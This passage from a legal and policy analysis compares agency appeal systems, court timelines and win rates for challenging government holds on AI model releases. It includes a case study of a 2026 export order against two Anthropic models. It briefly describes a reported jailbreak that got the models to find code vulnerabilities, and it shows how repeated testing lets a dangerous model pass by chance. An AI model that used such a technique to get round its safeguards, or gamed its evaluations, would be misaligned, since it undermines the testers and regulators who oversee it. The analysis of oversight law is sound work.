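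The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate, and in an emergency its order takes effect immediately. The pilot can appeal to a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), where an administrative law judge hears the case.

The pilot can ask for a quick ruling on whether an emergency exists. Until April 2000, no administrative body reviewed that question, according to the NTSB's *Practice and procedures*. The pilot now has two days to file a petition. The regulation on FindLaw gives the FAA another two days to reply, and the judge rules without a hearing within five days of the petition. If the judge finds no emergency, the statute suspends the order while the appeal continues. The NTSB decided not to let either side appeal this ruling to the full Board, partly because a second review would hardly fit into five days.

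The appeal against the order itself is slower. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the pilot has ten days to file it, and the judge must complete the hearing within 30 days unless the pilot waives the limit. Both sides present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, usually over one or two days. Under the NTSB's rules, the FAA bears the burden of proof. The pilot must surrender the certificate in the meantime.

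The NTSB's guide states no consequence for missing either deadline, and it does not report how often judges meet the deadlines or how often pilots win. It is therefore good evidence of how to design a fast appeal, but not of how well such an appeal performs.

A pilot who loses an appeal can go to a federal district court. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* notes that a statute, the Pilot's Bill of Rights, requires the court to give the FAA's decision "full independent review." In emergency cases the court must also act quickly. Courts usually defer much more to agencies on technical questions, but Congress could require the same independent review for AI holds if it wanted judges to examine the evidence more closely.

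### Emergency pipeline orders

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, can issue emergency orders restricting a pipeline's operations without a prior hearing. Federal regulations limit these orders to an "imminent hazard" (eCFR). PHMSA (2019) wrote the appeal procedures to carry out section 16 of the PIPES Act of 2016.

A pipeline operator can request a formal hearing before an administrative law judge. According to Bracewell's *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool*, a law firm's summary, the department must assign a judge within three days, PHMSA's lawyers have five days to respond, and the judge must decide within 25 days of receiving the petition. Under the APA's general rule for formal hearings, PHMSA has the burden of proof because it is the side proposing the order.

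This system has the strongest remedy for delay. The order remains in force during the review, but under the PIPES Act it expires if the agency has not decided the petition within 30 days, unless the agency finds in writing that the imminent hazard still exists. The operator can then challenge the order in a district court, which must expedite the case.

The same rule would help an AI developer even if officials signed the written finding every time. They would have to look at the evidence again and take responsibility for the answer, and the developer would not have to argue about whether it had a final decision to challenge. An official could still sign a short, standard statement in a few minutes, but a statute could prevent that by requiring the finding to cite current test results.

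Bracewell's account describes the procedure but not its results, so it does not show whether judges keep to the 25-day limit in technically difficult cases.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the only one of these appeal systems that might apply to an AI model today. The Under Secretary who heads BIS decides appeals or delegates them to another official. Under BIS's *Part 756*, a company has 45 days to file an appeal, with a full written statement of why BIS should reverse or change its action. The Under Secretary can grant or refuse an informal hearing.

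The rules require a decision "within a reasonable time," with written reasons, but set no fixed deadline and provide no remedy for delay. Because Congress has exempted export controls from the APA's duty of timely decision, a company has few ways to enforce the requirement. The rules also assign no burden of proof. The bureau's action stays in force unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

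Many decisions cannot be appealed through this system, including decisions to issue a regulation and refusals to take a firm off the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. A developer could therefore appeal an order addressed to it, but not a new regulation that covered its model.

Part 756 does not require the bureau to publish how many appeals it receives or how they end. A 2026 case under separate rules for temporary export bans offers one limited example of the bureau's practice. PolicyRisk's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal* reports that the appeal arrived on February 11, a judge recommended dismissal on May 14, and the Under Secretary dismissed the appeal on May 26. The ban had expired three years earlier, so the case was moot and there was little reason to hurry. But it shows that the Under Secretary can make the final decision even when a judge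 hears the appeal.

### The four designs compared

| System | Who decides | Time limit for the reviewer | Burden of proof | Order in force during appeal? | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug disputes | The next manager up | 30 days to respond, with possible restarts | None stated | Yes, unless the FDA grants a separate stay | The FDA explains the delay and records a missed goal |
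| NTSB review of FAA emergency orders | A judge at a separate agency | 5 days on the emergency; 30 days to finish the hearing | The FAA, in the appeal against the order | Yes, unless the judge finds no emergency | No consequence in the NTSB's guide |
| PHMSA emergency orders | An administrative law judge, if the operator requests a formal hearing | 25 days | PHMSA | Yes | The order expires after 30 days unless PHMSA finds that the hazard continues |
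| BIS export decisions | The Under Secretary | "A reasonable time" | None stated | Yes, unless the Under Secretary suspends it | No consequence in the rules |

Only the five-day aviation ruling could reliably help a developer during a first 30-day hold. The FDA and pipeline limits are almost as long as the hold, so they would be useful mainly against an extension. BIS allows 45 days to file an appeal, more than twice as long as the June 2026 export controls lasted.

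The aviation system is quick because the judge answers a narrower question. In an AI appeal, a judge could similarly rule within a few days on whether the model is dangerous enough to stay off the market during the appeal, and leave the full dispute over the tests for later.

### A reviewer inside or outside the agency

A manager inside the agency can start work at once, question the original reviewers directly, and may find an answer that neither side proposed. In another of Torrente and Kaur's cases, a company and the FDA's reviewers disagreed about how to handle missing trial data. The senior office rejected both methods and denied the appeal, but it suggested a third method that a judge without statistical training would have been unlikely to think of. When the company applied that method, the result was statistically significant and the FDA approved the drug.

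The obvious objection to internal appeals is that the agency is judging its own case. The manager who hears the appeal supervises the people who made the decision and may have helped set the policy behind it. That could explain the low success rate of FDA appeals, but it is also possible that most appeals were weak, or that managers had corrected the worst mistakes before the decision went out. The study's figures are not enough to tell which is true. Still, only one of 29 higher-level appeals ended in a complete reversal, so a developer should not expect much from appealing to a second manager.

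An outside judge has less reason to protect the original decision, but may not understand it. Aviation cases often concern what a pilot did on a particular day, which a judge can decide after hearing witnesses. An AI case might depend on whether a model's success in attacking a simulated network predicts success against a real one. Without technical staff, a judge would have to choose between the parties' experts, and might defer to the agency's.

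Outside scientists would solve that problem, but the FDA's experience with them is discouraging. Its rules allow a panel of scientific peers, called a Public Board of Inquiry, to hear a dispute. Golden reports that the agency has used one only twice, for the sweetener aspartame and the contraceptive Depo-Provera. The aspartame approval process took eight years.

At the FDA's medical device center, an advisory panel can hear the company and the agency's staff as opposing parties, and its chair writes a report that records any dissent. The panel only recommends an outcome, and the center's director or the Commissioner makes the final decision. A company normally has to go through review by a supervisor first, so this route is not quick.

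For AI holds, the best arrangement would probably be a judge from outside the agency, with technical experts who work for the judge and not for either side. A permanent board would be hard to justify because it might have very little to do. The FDA's drug center received an average of 14 appeals a year in the 2003 to 2014 study, and far fewer companies build frontier AI models than develop drugs. The government could instead keep a list of experts who already have security clearances and can start within a day or two. Finding experts with no ties to the developer or its rivals would be difficult because many work for AI companies.

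### What an AI appeal would need

The person who decides the appeal should have had no part in the original finding. This is hard to arrange when the order comes from the top of a department. If the Under Secretary had approved an export order, an appeal under Part 756 would go back to the same office. If a cabinet secretary had signed the order, nobody in the department could overrule it. A statute could avoid this by having a lower official issue the first hold, or by sending appeals outside the department.

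A developer would also need to see the test results. A company appealing an FDA decision usually knows the evidence because it ran the trials, but in an AI review the government may run the tests, and the developer may learn only that its model failed. An appeal limited to the existing file would then be almost useless, because the developer would not know what was in it. The aviation rules are a better model because the NTSB lets the parties question witnesses under oath before the hearing.

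Besides the score, the developer should get the version of the model tested, the instructions and tools the testers gave the model, the number of attempts and a record of what the model did. The agency could protect its test questions by limiting access to a few named employees or an outside expert and forbidding them to use the material for training.

Some of the evidence may be classified. Part 756 allows the government to show such evidence to a court in private, without the company present, but has no procedure for sharing it with the company during the internal appeal. An AI appeal should at least give the developer an unclassified summary detailed enough to answer. The reviewer would need a security clearance and should see the original evidence to check that the summary is fair. If a summary would reveal too much, a lawyer or expert with a clearance could argue the developer's side,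 but could not discuss the classified details with the developer, whose engineers may be the only people who can spot a mistake.

Finally, the reviewer should be able to order a new test. The FDA has good reasons to exclude new evidence from appeals, since another clinical trial can take years and the original reviewers should see the results first. But many AI tests take only hours or days, so a rerun could quickly settle whether the testers had used the wrong version or switched off a safeguard that customers would always have. A rerun would be less useful if both sides accepted the results but disagreed about how much risk was tolerable.

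Repeat tests need rules too, because a dangerous model can pass by luck. Suppose a model fails if it breaks into a network in five or more of ten attempts, and its true success rate is 50%. It has about a 38% chance of passing any one test. If the developer could ask for three tests and keep the best result, the chance would rise to about 76%. The reviewer should fix the number of attempts in advance and combine the results of all valid tests of the same version. If the developer has changed the model, the new version needs its own test, and the appeal rules should specify whether the time limit restarts.

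## Statistics on how long court challenges take and who wins

Three of the four internal appeal systems give the reviewer about 30 days. Federal courts usually take much longer. In the year ending September 30, 2025, the D.C. Circuit took a median of 17.1 months to decide an agency case on the merits, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*. The median for all the regional courts of appeals was 13.7 months.

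### Time to a decision

The D.C. Circuit's figure comes from only 86 cases, but the previous year's edition, U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C* (2025), had a similar median of 16.6 months. In the latest table, circuit medians ranged from 8.5 months in the Fifth Circuit to 21.8 in the Second. The Ninth Circuit's median was 13.8 months, but it decided about 90% of its agency cases without oral argument, which it would be less likely to do in a technical dispute over an AI model.

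The table also gives median times for each stage. In the D.C. Circuit, the side defending the decision filed its last brief after 7.0 months, argument or submission followed 4.2 months later, and the ruling came 5.7 months after argument. A 180-day hold would normally end before the agency filed its last brief.

These figures would apply to a developer if Congress sent challenges to AI holds straight to a court of appeals. Today the developer would start in a district court. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* lists the median time for a civil case in 2024 as 6.6 months in the Southern District of New York and 7.3 months in Maryland. Those medians cover every kind of civil case, including many that the parties settled or dropped. For cases that reached the pretrial stage, the medians were about twice as long, at 13.8 and 14.7 months.

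A suit under the APA may move faster than other contested cases because the judge normally works from the administrative record and seldom needs to hold a trial. But federal rules normally give the government 60 days to answer a complaint, twice the length of a 30-day hold. The district court in Washington, D.C., where a developer could also sue, had 6,464 pending cases in March 2025, up from 5,326 five years earlier, according to U.S. Courts.

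The losing side can then appeal. For civil and criminal appeals decided on the merits in the year to September 2025, the median appeal took 10.2 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A*. The median time from the first filing in the trial court to the appeals court's decision was 33.6 months. In the year to June 2026, the D.C. Circuit's median for appeals of all kinds was 10.9 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. This suggests that agency cases are among the court's slower ones.

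The table below compares some of these medians, converted to days, with holds of three lengths. It also includes three cases from earlier sections. It assumes that the developer goes to court on the first day of the hold.

| Route to a decision | Days | 30-day hold | 90-day hold | 180-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median agency case, D.C. Circuit | 520 | Over | Over | Over |
| Median agency case, all circuits | 417 | Over | Over | Over |
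| TikTok's challenge, through two courts | 255 | Over | Over | Over |
| Median civil case, Southern District of New York | 201 | Over | Over | Over |
| Preliminary injunction in *Doe v. Trump* | 108 | Over | Over | In force |
| Median original proceeding, D.C. Circuit | 79 | Over | In force | In force |
| Empire Wind's preliminary injunction | 24 | In force | In force | In force |

At the D.C. Circuit's median pace, the court would rule during the eighteenth consecutive 30-day hold, the sixth 90-day hold or the third 180-day hold. A developer under a single hold of any of these lengths would therefore need interim relief or an unusually fast ruling to get help from the court before the hold expired.

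The 79-day figure probably understates how long a strong delay case takes. "Original proceedings" include petitions for mandamus, which are used to start a delay case in a court of appeals. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4D* gives the D.C. Circuit's median as 2.6 months, but the 36 cases behind it were not limited to agency delay, and the court decided 35 of them without oral argument. Judges can reject a weak petition quickly, but a strong one usually takes longer because the court asks the agency to respond and may give it time to act.

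The medians for agency appeals have a different bias. They cover only cases that judges decided on the merits, so they leave out suits that ended early because the agency lifted its order. They also mix urgent cases with routine ones.

### What expedition changes

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1657, each federal court decides the order in which it hears civil cases, but it must expedite any action for a temporary or preliminary injunction, and any other action if a party shows good cause. A party can show good cause by asserting a right under the Constitution or a federal statute in circumstances that justify expediting the case. Congress passed the section in 1984 to replace dozens of laws that each required courts to hear one type of case first.

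A developer that asks for a preliminary injunction therefore gets priority automatically, but the statute sets no time limit. The wait depends heavily on the judge and the facts, and was 24 days in the Empire Wind case and 108 days in *Doe v. Trump*. A developer with a deadline as specific as Empire Wind's should state that deadline in its first filing.

A district judge can also combine the injunction hearing with a trial on the merits, so that the developer gets a final judgment without a second round of hearings. The judge in a class action by Afghan and Iraqi visa applicants did this, according to the D.C. Circuit, and ruled in September 2019 that the government had unreasonably delayed their applications. Appeals in the case were still going on in 2024.

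A party that wants a faster decision from a court of appeals has to file a motion to expedite. The D.C. Circuit grants these motions very rarely, according to its handbook, and expects the party to show that delay will cause irreparable injury and that the agency's decision is open to substantial challenge. The Ninth Circuit's rules are more helpful to a developer under a short hold, because the risk that an appeal will become moot counts as good cause for expediting it.

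If the court agrees to expedite a case, it can shorten the time for briefs, hear argument sooner and prioritize writing the opinion. The D.C. Circuit decided TikTok's expedited case in 213 days, about 40% of its median for agency cases. At that pace, a 180-day hold would still end before the court ruled. A faster schedule can also hurt the developer, which may need time to study the government's test results before it can explain what is wrong with them.

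Congress can give a type of case priority by statute, as it has for challenges to emergency orders against pilots and pipeline operators, but judges still decide how quickly to proceed. A developer would get more certainty from a statute that also limited how long the hold could last without a ruling.

### How delay suits end

There appears to be no national count of how delay suits end. Gavoor and Platt's *Agency Delay and the Courts* (2025) lists eight circuits that use the TRAC factors or a similar test, and quotes a description of the results as "highly fact-specific and often difficult to predict." The Congressional Research Service, summarizing legal decisions, found that courts generally order prompt action when an agency misses a statutory deadline, but it did not calculate a success rate.

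The largest modern group of these suits comes from immigration, where applicants typically ask a judge to make the government decide a visa or other application. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a Syracuse University research center unconnected with the 1984 TRAC case, counted 2,719 immigration mandamus suits in 2021 and 5,284 in 2022, and projected nearly 7,000 for the 2023 fiscal year. Its monthly count rose from 184 in January 2021 to 667 in August 2022.

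These figures count suits filed and do not show who won. Later totals are even less useful here. The Washington Examiner's *Wrongful detention suits fuel unprecedented uptick in federal cases* reports more than 41,000 immigration suits in the year to March 2026, but challenges to detention drove the increase.

The Afghan and Iraqi applicants won. In another case, immigrant investors who had waited several years for a decision had their suit dismissed at the first stage, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal (Pillard, 2023). In *Liu et al v. Wolf et al* (2021), in the Washington district court, all but one of the investors received their approvals while the suit was pending, and the judge dismissed their claims as moot. Counting every dismissal as a loss would therefore misclassify investors who got the approvals they wanted.

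Chen's case, in which the agency approved his application one business day after he appealed, is harder still to classify. The government won in the district court, but the Second Circuit vacated that judgment when it found the case moot. Tutt and colleagues, who represent Chen and so have an interest in the claim, say the government often moots appeals this way, but they give no count. Locke Immigration, a law firm that brings delay suits, reports from its own experience that many of these suits end within the government's 60-day response period because the agency acts.

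The success rate of these lawsuits depends heavily on how it is counted. Suppose 100 applicants sue. The agency decides 60 of their applications before a judge rules, and the courts then rule for 10 of the remaining applicants and against 30. Applicants win 25% of the cases that judges decide and 10% of the suits filed, yet at least 70% get a decision on their applications.

Even the 70% does not measure what the suits achieved, because the agency would have decided some of the 60 applications at about the same time anyway. To estimate the effect of suing, a researcher would need to compare these applicants with similar ones who did not sue. Some of the decisions may also have been refusals.

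An AI developer may not get the same quick response. An immigration office can often end a suit by having one officer finish one file, with little risk to anyone else. An agency that lifts the hold on a frontier model to end a suit takes a much bigger risk if its testers are still worried.

### How often agencies win

Studies of arbitrary-and-capricious review are the most relevant to a technical finding. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, examined how federal appeals judges voted on decisions of the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board between 1996 and 2006. They classed a decision as liberal if a company challenged it, and as conservative if an environmental group or a union did. Democratic appointees were much more likely to strike down conservative decisions, and Republican appointees were much more likely to strike down liberal ones. The differences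 were especially large when all the judges on a panel were appointed by presidents of the same party.

Miles and Sunstein doubted that this kind of review was a neutral safeguard against agency error and suggested that courts might soften it, though they did not conclude that politics dominated the votes. In a companion paper, *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (2008), they reported a similar pattern when judges interpreted statutes. Strauss, a law professor at Columbia, replied that the problem was not new and that the existing doctrines were more reasonable than Miles and Sunstein suggested.

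A developer would have trouble using these results to predict its chances of winning. Under the study's method, a hold on an American AI company would count as a liberal decision because a company challenged it, even if a Republican administration imposed it. The study also covered only two agencies, neither of which tests software.

Richard Pierce's 2011 survey of research on judicial review found that courts upheld agencies about two-thirds of the time, and that the rate varied fairly little between legal standards. That rate is a reasonable starting estimate of an agency's chance of winning a developer's suit, though the underlying cases are old and mostly concern ordinary regulation rather than emergencies.

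#### Counts since *Loper Bright*

More recent studies examine whether courts accepted an agency's reading of a statute, rather than its technical findings. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), the usual baseline, covers 1,558 agency interpretations in appeals court decisions from 2003 through 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them. The rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when the court applied *Chevron* deference than when it did not.

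Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, looked at 91 cases from the 14 months after the Supreme Court ended that deference. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57%. The results varied widely with how the judge read the statute:

| What the court decided about the statute | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier precedent had settled its meaning | 5 | 5 |
| Its meaning was clear | 19 | 4 |
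| It gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| It was ambiguous, and the judge chose the best reading | 49 | 27 |

The 16 wins in 18 cases overstate how much an AI agency would gain from a statute that gives it discretion. A judge who concludes that Congress gave the agency discretion has already settled much of the case in the agency's favor, and agencies that lost on that point appear in other rows. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate would run from about 67% to 97%.

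The 91 cases are also a small selection, since courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in its first six months, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025). A "win" means only that the court accepted the agency's reading, and courts struck down a few of the rules for other reasons. Goodwin and Holm wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, which supports regulation. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group on the other side, read the same decline as a success. Its *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) argues that judges were supposed to rein in agencies that had exceeded their powers.

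The study covering the longest period casts doubt on whether deference rules affect win rates much. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, started with about 500,000 published federal decisions and identified roughly 25,000 appeals court cases in which an agency had interpreted a statute. One language model summarized each decision, and a second, trained on cases that law students had labeled, classified each case by whether the agency had won. Agencies won 58% of these cases on average between 1920 and 2020. Stiglitz found no consistent change in their win rate after the courts became more deferential in the late 1930s or after *Chevron* in 1984.

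The history of drug regulation supports this finding on a smaller scale. *FDA After Loper Bright* reviewed litigation in the decade before *Chevron* and found that the FDA generally won disputes over its statutes even then. That is encouraging for an AI agency that reviews products before release, but the FDA had a detailed statute and decades of experience.

### Which disputes reach a judge

Deference can make a difference even if agencies' win rate stays steady, because agencies can change what they do. Stiglitz explains this with a simple model. An agency chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each judge has a limit on how bold a reading they will accept, and these limits are spread evenly along the scale. A reading of boldness *x* therefore has a 1 − *x* chance of surviving. If the agency gains *x* when it wins and nothing when it loses, its expected gain is *x*(1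 − *x*). This is highest when *x* is 0.5, so the agency wins half its cases.

Now suppose a new rule of deference makes every judge accept readings that are bolder by 0.2. If the agency kept *x* at 0.5, it would win 70% of the time. But its expected gain is now *x*(1.2 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 0.6, where it wins only 60% of the time. The agency's added boldness cancels half of the rule's effect on the win rate. Similarly, an AI agency that expected deference might extend holds on weaker evidence. Its win rate in court would then rise only a little, even if developers were much worse off.

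The choice of which disputes to litigate also distorts the figures. In a 1984 article that Stiglitz discusses, Priest and Klein argued that parties settle the clear cases and go to court over the close ones, so win rates are a poor guide to the legal standard. Stiglitz thinks this matters less for major regulations, because someone nearly always sues. For example, an internal EPA audit found that challengers had contested 80% of the agency's rules.

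An AI hold would be more like a private dispute, because one company and one agency could negotiate a new safeguard or a limited release. The agency could also drop its weakest cases. If developers challenged ten holds, five of them unjustified, and the agency lifted four of those five before a ruling, it could win five of the remaining six. Its success rate would then be 83%, even though half of the challenged holds were unjustified.

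## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The dispute over the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic ended before a ruling, so win rates leave it out. It is the closest the United States has come to a contested release hold. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a license to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic negotiated rather than sue, but one of its customers filed a lawsuit.

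### Eighteen days in June

The dispute began when security researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license for foreign nationals to access Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

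Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later suit over government records. On June 26 the government let a limited group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It has not published their names or explained how it chose them. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day.

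The two sides described the jailbreak very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's version, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said the administration imposed the export controls as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

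Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique mainly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, in thousands of hours of testing. It also argued that the government's standard would stop almost every new model, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect.

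Neither account settles who was right. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it a reason not to exaggerate the problem, but Amazon also competes with Anthropic. Rasser notes that it is unclear whether anyone independent checked the finding. The accounts may be partly compatible, because a technique that exposed minor flaws in one demonstration might also expose serious ones. Testers could have checked this by trying the technique on harder targets and comparing the results with those of rival models.

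### An order in a private letter

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally acts through public rules, but it can use such a letter to notify a single company privately that the company now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately.

The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never used one as broadly as the June letter, which covered every foreign national in the world and applied to products previously free of export restrictions.

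The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two legal provisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines both. One, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It helps the government because it lists informing a person of a license requirement as one way to impose such controls. A challenger could still ask whether Commerce had first identified the technology through the interagency process required by the same section, which includes public comment.

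The other provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a much worse fit. It covers military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served, and it also applied to people outside those countries with no intelligence role, such as a software engineer in Canada.

Anthropic could in principle have applied for a license, but the department's rules give officials up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, five times as long as the order lasted. Anthropic could also have appealed under Part 756, but only by asking the Under Secretary to overrule the Secretary, who had signed the letter.

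There is no public sign that Anthropic did either, but BIS treats both kinds of filing as confidential, so it may have filed without a public record. Anthropic's public response was to negotiate. It called the order a misunderstanding on the first day. When a customer sued the US government 11 days later, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*.

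### Whether using a model is an export

Export law covers sending controlled technology abroad. It also covers a "deemed export," which means releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer a copy of Fable 5's weights, that would probably count. But a customer who types a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

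Harvard Law Review argues that this exchange is not a release. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release requires a person to learn something about the underlying technology, and that "potential access" is not enough. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A person who uses Fable through the cloud never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

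The government's best reply would be that access amounts to a slow release if enough of a model's answers can reproduce much of it. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. But the rules on ordinary software weaken this argument, because they exclude object code, the version that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

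Rozenshtein suggests that the government could treat a model's answers as technology. Under the rules, technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This theory would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. To defend the June order on this basis, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

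Congress may also have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. A court could infer from the bill that current law does not cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to clarify existing law.

The department had a stronger case for restricting foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. But an order limited to them would have left the public able to use the jailbreak while denying access to some of the researchers who could fix it.

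### What remains without the APA

In an ordinary APA suit, a judge would have decided independently what "export" means, then asked whether Commerce had a reasoned basis for its finding. Anthropic had promising arguments on the second question because the letter gave no details of the danger, other companies' models could reportedly find the same flaws, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

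The exemption in 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) rules out that kind of review and a stay under section 705. It arguably also removes the act's waiver of government immunity, which is a good reason to name officials such as Lutnick as defendants.

A challenger might reply that the exemption does not apply because issuing an order the export statute does not authorize is not a function "under" that statute. A court would probably be wary of this argument, since it would let almost any plaintiff escape the exemption by alleging that the agency had misread the law.

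Congress preserved formal hearings for companies facing civil penalties under the export statute, but a developer would have to violate the order to get one. Willful violations are also crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so a sensible company would not choose this route.

#### Ultra vires claims

The Supreme Court read ultra vires claims very narrowly in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas, and the state and a landowning business challenged the license. The review statute required challengers to have been parties to the Commission's proceeding, and neither had been. The Court held, six to three, that they could not use an ultra vires claim to avoid that requirement.

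Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the agency must have gone entirely beyond its powers and violated a "specific prohibition" in a statute. He added that the claim is unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or foreclosed every other form of review. He also wrote that such claims rarely succeed, borrowing an earlier case's comparison to a Hail Mary pass in football.

The D.C. Circuit had already applied a similar standard to export controls. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), FedEx objected to rules that made it liable for helping with illegal exports even if it did not know about the violation. The company said the rules forced it to stop serving some foreign customers or risk penalties. It lost in the district court and again on appeal in 2022. The D.C. Circuit considered the ultra vires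 claim despite the APA exemption, but rejected it because Commerce had not plainly exceeded a limit set by Congress. In the same year, the court refused to suspend export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, for much the same reason.

The best ultra vires argument against the June order would start from the statute's definition of an export, which refers to sending an item out of the country and to releasing technology or source code to a foreign person. This argument would be stronger than one based on the mismatch with section 744.22, because breaking a regulation is not the same as violating a statutory prohibition. But the definition is not worded as a prohibition, and Rozenshtein, who criticized the order's lack of standards, still found its legal framework "facially plausible." If the government's reading is plausible, an ultra vires claim will probably fail, even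 if a judge would reject that reading in an ordinary case.

#### Constitutional claims

Because Fable 5 was already on sale, Anthropic could have relied on the Ralls wind farm case to demand the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond. Even if it had won, the order could have stayed in force.

A retaliation claim would challenge the motive for the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and a judge later found in a separate dispute that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic would still have needed evidence that Commerce shared this motive. Commerce could have cited Amazon's findings as an independent reason for the order. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration,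 accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

Export licensing has also been challenged on free-speech grounds. The government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get an export license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that this system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. It objected that a decision could be delayed indefinitely once officials referred an application to the President, that applicants had no meaningful judicial review, and that internal appeals only had to end within "a reasonable time," a phrase Part 756 still uses.

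The Bernstein ruling is not precedent because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules. A developer could repeat the ruling's reasoning but would have to persuade a court that offering access to a commercial model is speech. Bernstein's argument was simpler because programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run.

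### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

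MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond what the export control statute, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allow. IEEPA lets the President restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. The letter had relied on the export control statute, but Legion was trying to rule out IEEPA as another possible legal basis for the order.

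The Berman Amendment bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials," such as books, films and news. Legion argued that Fable and its answers belonged in that category. A 2020 ruling on TikTok gave this argument some support. Commerce had used IEEPA to ban new downloads of the app, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked the ban because it probably violated the amendment and other limits on IEEPA. He ruled four days after TikTok asked for an injunction, just before the ban took effect.

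That case shows how fast a judge can act against a Commerce order with a known start date. The order against Anthropic took effect immediately, so Legion had no such date to give the court. The TikTok ruling also helps only if the government has to rely on IEEPA, because the export control rules have no equivalent of the Berman Amendment.

#### The major questions argument

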